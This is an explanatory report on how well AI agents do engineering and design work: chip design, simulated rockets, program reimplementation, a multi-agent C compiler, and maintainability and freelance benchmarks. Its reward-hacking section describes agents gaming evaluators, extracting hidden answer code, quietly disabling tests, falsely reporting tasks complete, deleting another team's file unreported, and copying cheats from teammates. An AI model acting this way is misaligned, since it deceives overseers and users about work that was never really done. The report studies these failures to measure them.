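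The fault was in the part of the processor that predicts whether a read from memory should wait. It had learned to delay a certain read, and the delay prevented the conflict that would have corrected the prediction, so the processor could never unlearn it. An agent rejected the new version after two runs on the board, more than three hours before the full simulation confirmed the result. Other agents then traced the fault and fixed it.

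The agents did good engineering here, but they depended on people to give them a fast enough way to run the long test. Of the 29 candidate designs in the records for the three late changes, 27 went through simulation, six reached the FPGA stage and only two ran on the board. As in Owen and Bye's training experiments, an agent can run the long test on only a few candidates, and a shorter test that is slightly wrong can eliminate the best one.

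Errors also cost more in hardware than in software. In 1994, Intel took a $475 million charge over its Pentium processor because a few missing table entries made the chip divide some numbers incorrectly. Intel had to offer replacements for a mistake that a software company could have fixed with an update. This is why formal proofs matter so much in AI-assisted chip design. They let a company accept a strange-looking rewrite without trusting the model that wrote it.

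### Rockets, aircraft and other physical products

Most physical products have no equivalent of that proof. For example, the stiffness of a shelf bracket made from a rectangular bar grows with the bar's width times the cube of its depth, while its weight grows only with width times depth. Making the bar twice as deep and half as wide makes it four times as stiff without changing its weight. An optimiser that scores stiffness for a given weight will keep doing this until the bracket is a tall, thin blade that buckles sideways under load. An engineer would add a check for buckling, and then perhaps checks for metal fatigue, rust and whether a welder can reach the joint, some of which are hard to calculate.

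In April 2025, Toby Simonds compared AI models with human experts at designing high-powered rockets. The rockets had to reach a target altitude or land close to a chosen point, and a flight simulator scored each design. The leading general-purpose models of the time had the relevant engineering knowledge but made poor use of the simulator's feedback and scored below the experts. A much smaller model beat the experts after reinforcement learning on the task. This fits the pattern in software, where a reliable automatic score makes rapid training possible. But the winning model was specialized for rocket design, and the general-purpose models that lost are now well out of date.

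More recent tests cover a wider range of hardware. The optical device test by Momeni and colleagues resembles the AMD work because both come with a complete evaluator. The electric aircraft test by Cole and colleagues is closer to ordinary engineering because its final test is hidden.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a benchmark covering 11 fields, including chip design and hardware design. At the start of November 2026, the best model scored 12% overall. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of the month GPT-6.2 Astra led on the benchmark's 206 tasks, which 14 specialist suppliers helped to write. The overall score also covers fields such as law and biology, so it doesn't measure hardware skill alone. Still, the 12% score is a reason not to treat the AMD result as proof that models can do a chip engineer's whole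 job.

The rocket, aircraft and optical designs were tested only in simulation, and nobody built them. Because a simulator leaves things out, a search that tries enough designs may exploit those omissions and find one that works in simulation but would fail if built. NASA's evolved antenna passed a harder test, since engineers built it, measured its signal and sent it into orbit.

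## When the score is met and the aim is missed

A design can score well without giving people what they want, because the evaluator measures only a proxy for that. For example, a design might work in a simulator only because the simulator leaves something out. Most of the evidence that AI systems match or beat engineers consists of scores, so it matters how often such failures occur.

### What counts as reward hacking

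Reward hacking means raising the measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the measure. It doesn't require a motive. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. Another example is a medical model that detected pneumonia partly by recognising scans from hospitals where the disease was common. METR (2026) uses the narrower term "cheating" for exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids.

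The crate-packing program from the AlphaEvolve example shows how reward hacking differs from its neighbours:

| Case | What happens | Has the shop gained? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A bug drops an item from some orders, and the evaluator misses it | No, but the agent was trying to pack everything |
| Clever solution | The program packs items in an order that no one had thought of | Yes |
| Reward hacking | The program recognises the test orders and returns stored answers | No, because it cannot pack a new order |
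| Badly stated goal | The program saves a crate by putting bleach in with the bread | It uses fewer crates, but customers complain |

The bleach case is the hardest to classify. The agent did what the owner asked, and the owner left out a requirement. But if the agent knew that bleach could ruin the bread and used the omission to save a crate, this looks like reward hacking too. A good engineer would have asked the owner about the missing requirement.

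### When a better score makes things worse

A proxy can be useful up to a point and harmful beyond it. Suppose the shop buys loaves for $1.50 and sells them for $3. Each day, customers want 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 loaves, with equal probability. The shop orders 60, and the owner, who wants more profit, asks an agent to minimise unsold loaves.

| Loaves ordered | Average unsold | Average sales missed | Average profit |
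|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 0 | $30 |
| 50 | 12 | 2 | $39 |
| 40 | 6 | 6 | $42 |
| 30 | 2 | 12 | $39 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | $30 |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | $0 |

An agent that made two cuts of ten loaves and stopped would earn the shop an extra $12 a day. A more thorough agent would keep cutting until nothing went to waste, which would cancel the whole gain. Ordering no bread would also get a perfect score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

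The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for anything the score leaves out, but the penalty has to be large enough. The best-scoring order is still 20 loaves if a missed sale counts a tenth as much as an unsold loaf, but it is 40, which is also the most profitable order, if they count equally. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that AlphaEvolve may ignore a constraint when the penalty for breaking it is too small. It advises users to increase the penalty and to check the winning programs on data the search has not used.

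### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI, the company behind ALE-Agent, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote kernels for Nvidia's graphics chips. It started with operations written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It generated many versions of each kernel, kept a record of them and combined the best (Import AI, 2025). The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

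The evaluator was supposed to compare each kernel's output with the correct answer and then time the kernel. Users on X soon found a problem. One measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. A flaw in how the evaluator handled memory had let some kernels avoid the correctness check, so they could be very fast without producing the right answer.

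Sakana AI found that the system could exploit other weaknesses in the tasks. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company strengthened the evaluator, apologised for its "oversight" and began revising its paper.

The language model need not have intended to cheat. An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores best, and a flaw that yields a 100-fold gain will beat any genuine improvement. The size of the gain was also a warning, since AlphaEvolve's improvements to Google's kernels were 23% and 32%. A flaw that added only 10% would have been much harder to notice. This is why it matters that Google measured the benefit of its scheduling formula after deployment, and that AMD checked its rewritten circuits with separate software.

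### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Cheating can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

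| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on how cheating runs are counted. Suppose a model attempts one long task six times, succeeding honestly once, failing honestly twice and cheating three times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the cheating runs are left out and 67% if they count as successes. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so a few decisions about runs on those tasks can move the estimate a long way.

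The 11.3-hour figure measures what the model achieved by permitted means. It may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not cheated. Leaving out the runs in which it cheated avoids assuming that it would have failed those tasks, but this left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. It could also overstate the model's ability if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. The 270-hour figure measures how long a task can be before the model fails to get a pass by any means, including cheating, so it does not show that the model can do nearly seven weeks of engineering work.

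METR did not consider any of the three measurements robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report before publication, but METR says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

Other tests have also found that cheating has a large effect on scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Rogero cites a study by the coding company Cursor in which an auditor model judged that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on a software-repair benchmark came from retrieving a known solution. Without such an audit, a benchmark score may mostly measure how well the agent finds existing answers.

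### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

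| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report this. The agent did free the space, so this is closer to poor engineering judgement than to gaming a test.

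The test is too small to rank the best models. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between models that cheat in most runs and models that cheat in almost none is too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate is striking because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly in METR's evaluation five months earlier, but the two tests differ too much to measure the improvement. METR's tasks can be very long, and Rogero reports evidence that models cheat more severely when they are stuck. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) likewise found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. A rate of 0.8% on ordinary tasks therefore doesn't guarantee a similarly low rate on a difficult design project.

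It is also unclear whether cheating increases with capability. Rogero compares three studies. Two found that more capable models generally cheat more, though GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other. The third found the opposite.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, and a model can behave differently in a group than it does alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade the only way to pass it. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault.

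When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which stated that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

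When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw those cheats in the record still went on to cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

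These figures come from an unusual situation in which honest work could not pass, and many of the experiments used only one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a code project and ran Anthropic's coding agent on it 200 times. The agent never copied the cheat, but it never removed it either, and a careful engineer would probably have done something about it.

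Cheating can also spread when nobody has made the test faulty on purpose. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes 100 Gemini agents that worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the problem.

### Can models hold an abstract goal?

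There are three possible explanations for a model meeting the score but missing the aim. The model may be unable to hold an abstract goal. If so, a model asked for faster code would pursue a lower timer reading because it has no firm idea of faster code apart from that reading, and it would do even worse with a design brief, which has no timer. Training may instead have taught the model to raise scores even when it understands the aim. Or the evaluator may be at fault for accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones.

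If models cheat because they don't understand the aim, explaining it should reduce the cheating, and their reasoning should show no awareness of breaking a rule. If training causes the cheating, it should increase with reinforcement learning and differ between models trained differently. If a faulty evaluator alone explains the cheating, models tested with the same evaluator should behave alike.

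The models' written reasoning is fairly strong evidence that they often understand what the user wanted. Rogero quotes an OpenAI model that planned a way around a test during training and concluded, "Let's hack." *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found agents that reasoned they should not disable tests, then quietly disabled them. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 of 44 cases involve deception as well as going beyond the task's limits. An agent that hides what it did presumably has some idea of what the user wanted. But the reasoning is not always so candid. Rogero notes that 72% of the cheating episodes in Thaman's benchmark include an explicit rationale, and that models often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

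Experiments with instructions have had more mixed results. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero cites, a model cheated in 80% of runs, and asking it not to cheat made no difference. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in all ten runs of a similar task and that clearer instructions did not help, but an instruction more specific to the situation reduced this to three in ten. In Kouremetis's study, a detailed list of prohibitions and a warning of automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the original cheating may have come from an unclear goal, since looking up a published solution isn't obviously wrong until someone forbids it. An unclear goal can't explain why eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions.

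Rogero summarises the most direct evidence about training, a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. The researchers gave versions of o3 different beliefs about what users wanted and what the grading algorithm rewarded, then observed what the model did when these conflicted. The model tended to do what the grader rewarded, and this tendency grew stronger as training progressed. To show this pattern, the model had to be able to distinguish what users wanted from what the grader rewarded.

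Researchers at Anthropic found that models that learn to reward-hack in training also become more deceptive in other situations. Telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable reduces this effect. The reason is poorly understood, but the result suggests that the model learns something different when it follows instructions than when it breaks them.

Faulty evaluators create many of the opportunities to cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, advises that scoring functions must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming. In Vaid's experiments, a note that the test was faulty cut GPT-4.1's copying of cheats from 86% to 44%. But Claude Opus 5.5 and the models that copied the cheats faced the same kind of faulty test, so the fault can't explain why they behaved differently.

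METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to have completed them. In such cases, the agent may understand the aim but find it too hard to achieve.

Models can often identify the aim of a task, and the best current models usually respect it on ordinary tasks, so the general claim that models can't hold abstract goals is too strong. But holding a goal also requires pursuing it when there is an easier way to get a high score, and many models still fail at this.

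To separate the explanations further, researchers could give the same model the same design job with and without a visible score, and have experts judge the results blind. Hiding the score should improve the work if the model understood the aim but put the score ahead of it, and should not help if the model did not understand the aim. Even without a score, an agent may try to win approval it has not earned. Zhang found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of real coding sessions. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests, deleted one it could not convert and told the user the conversion was complete.

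## Whole programs built from a specification

An agent that has to reproduce an existing program has fewer ways to score well on the tests without doing what was intended, because a tester can run the original program on any input and compare the results. The goal is specified, but the agent still has much more to decide than AlphaEvolve, which only changes marked blocks of a working program.

The agent starts with an empty folder and has to reproduce the grocery shop's reordering program. It must divide the program into parts, choose how to record the stock and decide what to build first. Suppose it stores one number per product, such as 40 loaves. This works until perhaps the four-hundredth test, when it discovers that the old program writes off any loaf three days after delivery. Now it needs a separate record for each delivery, and every part of the program that uses the single number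 has to change. Nobody told the agent which structure to use, and its poor choice caused no failures in the first 399 tests.

A large reproduction task is therefore an open-ended design task on the inside, even though someone else has decided what the program should do.

### Rebuilding a program without seeing its code

The research institute Epoch AI developed the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR and released it in June 2026. It contains 25 existing programs, including data tools, compression software and interpreters for programming languages. For each one, the agent must write its own program that produces exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent gets the documentation and some sample tests, and it can run the original with any input, but it can't read the source code or use the internet.

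On average, 34% of these tests are hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing the right answers. Before scoring, Epoch AI also moves the agent's code to an environment that doesn't contain the original program, so a wrapper that calls the original would fail. When the developers explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded. This makes MirrorCode better protected against reward hacking than most of the tests in the previous section.

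The documentation rarely covers every case, so reading it isn't enough. ProgramBench, a similar benchmark that Meta released in May 2026, has 200 programs, including the SQLite database and the video tool FFmpeg. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, four leading agents spent 23–34% of their actions probing the original program. They had to guess a rule, write code for it, compare their program's output with the original's and revise the guess. This is real investigation, but it is unusually easy because running the original immediately gives the correct output for any input.

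In the best-known MirrorCode result, Claude Opus 4.7 reimplemented gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

That range is an estimate, and its upper end is more than eight times its lower end. The low estimate of two weeks is about 80 working hours, so the agent would still be faster unless that estimate were nearly six times too long. The difference in cost is larger. At the $800 a day assumed earlier for an engineer, two weeks of work costs $8,000, or 32 times what the agent cost.

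Strictly, the agent did not complete the task. MirrorCode counts a program as solved only if it passes every test, and the best gotree versions failed one of 2,001 tests, which covered a rarely used command for editing dates. This rule is harsh, since a program with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 2,000 independent tests would pass them all only 14% of the time. But someone replacing a program that other software depends on may need this level of accuracy.

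The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led with 56% at the benchmark's release, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. The 19-day run in the title cost $2,600. The benchmark's paper, quoted in Clark (2026), estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar. The 56% predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it probably understates what the best models can do now. Scores on Epoch AI's leaderboard aren't directly comparable with that figure, because the leaderboard leaves out the smallest programs and gives each attempt up to seven days and 10 billion tokens.

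The source code of many of these programs is public, so it was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models succeeded on some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation may still have helped the models, but it can't fully explain their successes.

For large programs with an exact reference, agents can already do in hours what would probably take an engineer weeks. METR similarly concluded that the models AI companies were using internally in early 2026 could complete projects of days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in reimplementation, but were significantly weaker when the work needed strategic judgement.

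### A C compiler from 16 agents

A C compiler translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. It is a large and intricate program, but also one of the best specified, because C has a published standard, large test suites and several mature compilers to compare against.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes an attempt by 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked for an optimising compiler, written in the language Rust, that would be compatible with the established compiler GCC, support several kinds of processor and compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Carlini specified a few design choices, including the general form of the compiler's internal representation of a program, but left the details open.

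The scaffold was very simple. In an endless loop, each agent chose a problem, wrote a small file to claim it, fixed the problem and merged the change into the shared code. No agent was in charge, but some had special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

Carlini spent most of the effort on the environment around the agents, especially the tests, because agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. At first this was straightforward, since each agent could take a different failing test. Then the team reached the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this with a new test program that used GCC as a reference:

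1. The test program compiles most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random group of the rest with the agents' compiler.
2. It combines them and checks whether the kernel works.
3. If the kernel works, the fault is not in that group of files.
4. If the kernel fails, the test program gives some of the group back to GCC and tries again, until it has narrowed the fault down.

If one file in a group of 64 is faulty, repeatedly halving the group finds it in six rounds. Different agents could then repair different files at the same time. The agents did the repairs, but a person worked out how to split one huge problem into many small ones. Simon thought this kind of structuring took much of the effort in design.

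After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, passed 99% of most compiler test suites and compiled the video game Doom. Carlini judged that writing the compiler personally would have cost far more.

However, the compiler was much worse than GCC, an established compiler. Even with all its optimisations on, it produced less efficient code than GCC does with all of its optimisations off. Carlini had asked for an optimising compiler and assigned an agent to improve the output, so efficiency was a stated requirement. The compiler also relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own version of that code exceeded 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32.

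Late in the project, new features and repairs frequently broke parts of the compiler that already worked. Carlini added stricter automatic checks but still couldn't remove several limitations, and he concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what the model could do.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler systems LLVM and Clang, was generally impressed with the result. In a review that the software developer Willison quotes, he called it "a competent textbook implementation", like the work of a strong undergraduate team. GCC is a demanding comparison because many specialists have worked on it for decades, and Opus 4.6 is now several generations old. The experiment is good evidence that agents could build a large working system in early 2026, but not that they could design one better than an expert could.

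### Rebuilding commercial games

In autumn 2026, hobbyists used an even closer comparison with an original to rebuild the source code of commercial video games. A finished game contains machine instructions, not the code its programmers wrote. In the most exacting version of this work, a contributor writes new source code for one function, compiles it and compares the result with the instructions in the game. A mismatch shows where the new code is wrong. Each function gives a separate result, so the agent can check its progress without finishing the whole game.

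404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) describes AI reverse engineering video games, work that used to take volunteer teams years. One of the hobbyists' main sites, decomp.dev, announced in October that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) notes that decompilation suits agents because they can check the result automatically against the original.

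A closer comparison with the original also leaves the agent less to design. An agent that must match a game's instructions has to follow much of the original's structure, whereas MirrorCode lets the agent choose the structure. *GameReplica* (2026), a benchmark of simple web games, leaves even more to the agent by showing it only the screen, so it has to infer the rules before it can write them.

### Would engineers accept the code?

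None of these comparisons covers how easy the new code is to work with. An engineer who has to maintain a program usually wants four things from it: a structure that a newcomer can follow, tests that would catch a mistake, documentation of what the code does and why, and the ability to change one thing without rewriting others. Two versions of the shop's ordering rule illustrate the last of these:

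```
# Version 1
def order_bread(stock, sales): return max(0, 3 * sales - stock)
def order_milk(stock, sales):  return max(0, 3 * sales - stock)
def order_fruit(stock, sales): return max(0, 3 * sales - stock)

# Version 2
DAYS_OF_STOCK = 3   # the supplier delivers every three days

def order(stock, daily_sales):
    return max(0, DAYS_OF_STOCK * daily_sales - stock)
```

Both versions order the same amounts and pass the same tests. If the supplier starts delivering every two days, an engineer changes one number in version 2. In version 1, the engineer has to find and change three numbers, with no explanation of what the 3 means, and the shop will over-order if they miss one.

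METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 found that code can pass tests and still not be ready to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and judged none ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time a person took to do the whole task.

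That study was small, its model is old, and its reviewers were METR staff. METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), fixed some of these problems. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. As Epoch AI explains, tests that failed on the old code should pass once the model's patch is applied, and tests that already passed should still pass.

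METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would in ordinary work. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as its baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

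Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests. Some of the rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not really fix the problem.

The tests can also reject good solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write such tests to check one particular change, so a different solution that is just as good may fail. METR looked for such failures and found them in only one of 27 problems, so they can't account for much of the gap in these three projects.

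METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. It improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so there was no sign that models had stopped improving in that area.

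### Current models on maintainability

Newer tests measure quality more directly, and the best models still do much worse on them than on ordinary coding benchmarks. One is *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task writing problems from their own projects and criteria for an acceptable solution. A solution gets zero if it fails any blocking criterion. The other criteria contribute to a weighted score.

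The tasks deliberately leave some requirements unstated, so they fall between a specification and a brief. For example, a request may describe a bug in one part of the code that a neighbouring part also has, and a thorough engineer would look there and fix both. The agent should also reuse what the project already has, follow its conventions and write tests that would catch real mistakes.

In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in the previous version of the benchmark, and the larger tasks widen the gaps between the models' scores. Kimi K3 trailed Opus 5.5 by about 10 points on the old version and by 28 on the new one.

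Solutions can earn partial credit, so a score of 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 45.5% of the patches. Cognition also doesn't give a score for engineers working under the same conditions, which might be well below 100%. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally accepted, partly because Cognition kept finding overlooked cases in the human code during review. Like the 68% in METR's study, this indicates that much accepted human work would fail a strict review too.

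SlopCodeBench, for which Snorkel AI publishes results, tests what happens as a program grows, which a single patch can't show. Agents extend their own code through a series of checkpoints, 196 in all across 36 problems. The benchmark measures how many checkpoints they solve, along with two signs of declining quality, erosion (bloat) and verbosity (unnecessary code). Lower scores are better on both quality measures.

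| Model and effort setting | Core function works | Solved by the strictest standard | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.9% | 14.3% | 0.66 | 0.38 | $3.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 69.4% | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 66.3% | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 74.0% | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |

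All four got the core function right at about 70% of checkpoints but met the strictest standard at only about 15%. An engineer who tried only the main features could easily think most of the work was finished.

The table also gives some reason to expect code quality to improve. GPT-6 Astra wrote much less unnecessary code than GPT-5.6 Sol at the same effort setting and almost the same cost, although it solved only slightly more checkpoints, so quality can improve separately from correctness. Astra's code was also tidier at higher effort, so developers can apparently improve quality somewhat by using more computing time. It is less clear whether quality will improve as fast as test scores have. In METR's study, the maintainers' scores rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, but this difference mostly disappeared when METR counted only models that were the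 best when they were released.

### If only agents read the code

Most of these standards exist because people have to read code. If agents do all the maintenance, a company may not care whether a newcomer could follow the structure. METR raised this possibility in 2025, noting that agents have memorised more than people, type faster and cost less.

A failed rewrite is also a less serious mistake now that rewriting is cheaper. Anthropic, in an account of how it moves large programs from one language to another, says that such a project used to occupy engineers for quarters or years and could leave them worse off if they never quite finished it. Now, at worst, they throw the attempt away and start again. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the model helped its engineers complete migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. If a company can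 replace a whole program in a few days, it has less reason to pay for code that will be pleasant to edit in five years.

This argument seems right about some kinds of quality. An agent probably loses little from unusual formatting, and it can find all three copies of the ordering rule faster than a person could. But the C compiler had no human maintainers either, and its agents still kept breaking one another's work. The agents in SlopCodeBench also extend code that they wrote themselves. Both cases show that agents have trouble maintaining agents' code, though they don't prove that untidy code caused the failures, since a bigger program is harder to extend however well it is written. METR itself thought it somewhat unlikely that the standards would stop mattering, because they become more useful as a project grows.

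Easy rewriting also depends on some of the qualities it is supposed to replace. An agent can rebuild a program safely only if it can check the new version against a good set of tests, an old version that behaves correctly, or something similar. In METR's first study, all four patches that passed the developers' tests lacked adequate tests of their own. A company that accepted hundreds of patches like these would gradually lose its ability to check a rewrite.

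The old program can't fill this gap on its own, because it doesn't show which behaviour was intended and which is a mistake. Suppose the shop's program orders 20 extra loaves every second Thursday. This might be a bug, or an earlier owner might have added it because a nearby factory pays its staff that day. An agent that reproduces the program exactly will keep the extra loaves either way. To decide whether the shop still needs them, the agent would need a written record of why the program orders them.

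## Paid commissions and delegated research work

A client's brief, like an old program, often omits the reasons behind it. When an agent working from a brief is unsure, it has no original program to run and must rely on the client's words and files. It may not learn that it misread them until the client judges the finished work.

### What a brief leaves out

Suppose the owner of the grocery shop wants a new bakery counter. They send a floor plan, six photographs and a spreadsheet of products, and ask for a construction drawing, a 3D model and two pictures to show the bank.

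The owner dislikes chrome but doesn't think to say so. The floor plan is older than the radiator, which is visible only at the edge of one photograph, so an agent that relies on the plan will put the counter in front of the radiator. The files also have to be consistent. If the agent notices the radiator late and shortens the counter by 20 cm in the drawing, it has to change the model and both pictures too, or the bank will approve a different counter from the one the carpenter builds.

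When a client commissions a counter, a program can check that the design files open and that the counter fits in the room, but not that the client will like it. AlphaEvolve's method of making thousands of versions and keeping the best-scoring ones therefore doesn't work for this kind of job. Human designers don't have a score either, so they ask the client questions and show early sketches.

### The Remote Labor Index

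*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) describes a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built from commissions like this one. It has 240 projects, most from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. Each consists of the brief, the client's files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very long projects raised the average to 28.9 hours, and some projects cost more than $10,000.

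The fields include game development, product design, architecture, data analysis and video animation. One project asks for architectural plans and a 3D model of a home made from a shipping container, and another asks for animations that show off a new earbud design. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, so the projects are more self-contained than much freelance work and don't test whether an agent asks good questions.

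For each project, three human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The evaluators stand in for the client, so the original client's unwritten preferences can affect the result only if they show in the professional's version.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5% of projects, or about six of them. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the agents' failures into overlapping groups. About 46% of the failed projects were poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and 15% had inconsistencies between files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In some architectural work, the house looked different from one picture to the next.

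The few successes were mostly in audio editing, writing, simple data displays and images such as logos and advertisements. These are design tasks too, but an agent can produce most of them as a single file. Agents did badly when a design had to be consistent in three dimensions or work when somebody used it, probably because they had trouble inspecting what they had made.

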